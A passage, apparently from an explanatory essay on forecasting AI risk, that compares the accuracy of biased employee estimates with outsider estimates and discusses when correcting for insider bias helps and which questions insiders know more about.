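| Employees | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Outsiders | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Employees, after adding 2 points | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |

The biased employees were more accurate than the unbiased outsiders, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Averaging the two groups' estimates would work well here, but only because one group's estimates happen to be too high and the other's too low.

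Correcting the employees' average works best if the analyst knows the size of the bias. An analyst who adds 2 points when there is no bias creates a 2-point error. With a large group, a correction helps only if the true bias is more than half the size of the correction. This is a good reason to show several corrections side by side rather than build one into the headline figure.

The objection also applies much more to some questions than to others. An engineer who has read every test result on her company's next model knows things about own-model risk that no outsider can know. But she knows little more than anyone else about what a rival laboratory or a foreign government will do, and world risk depends heavily on both.
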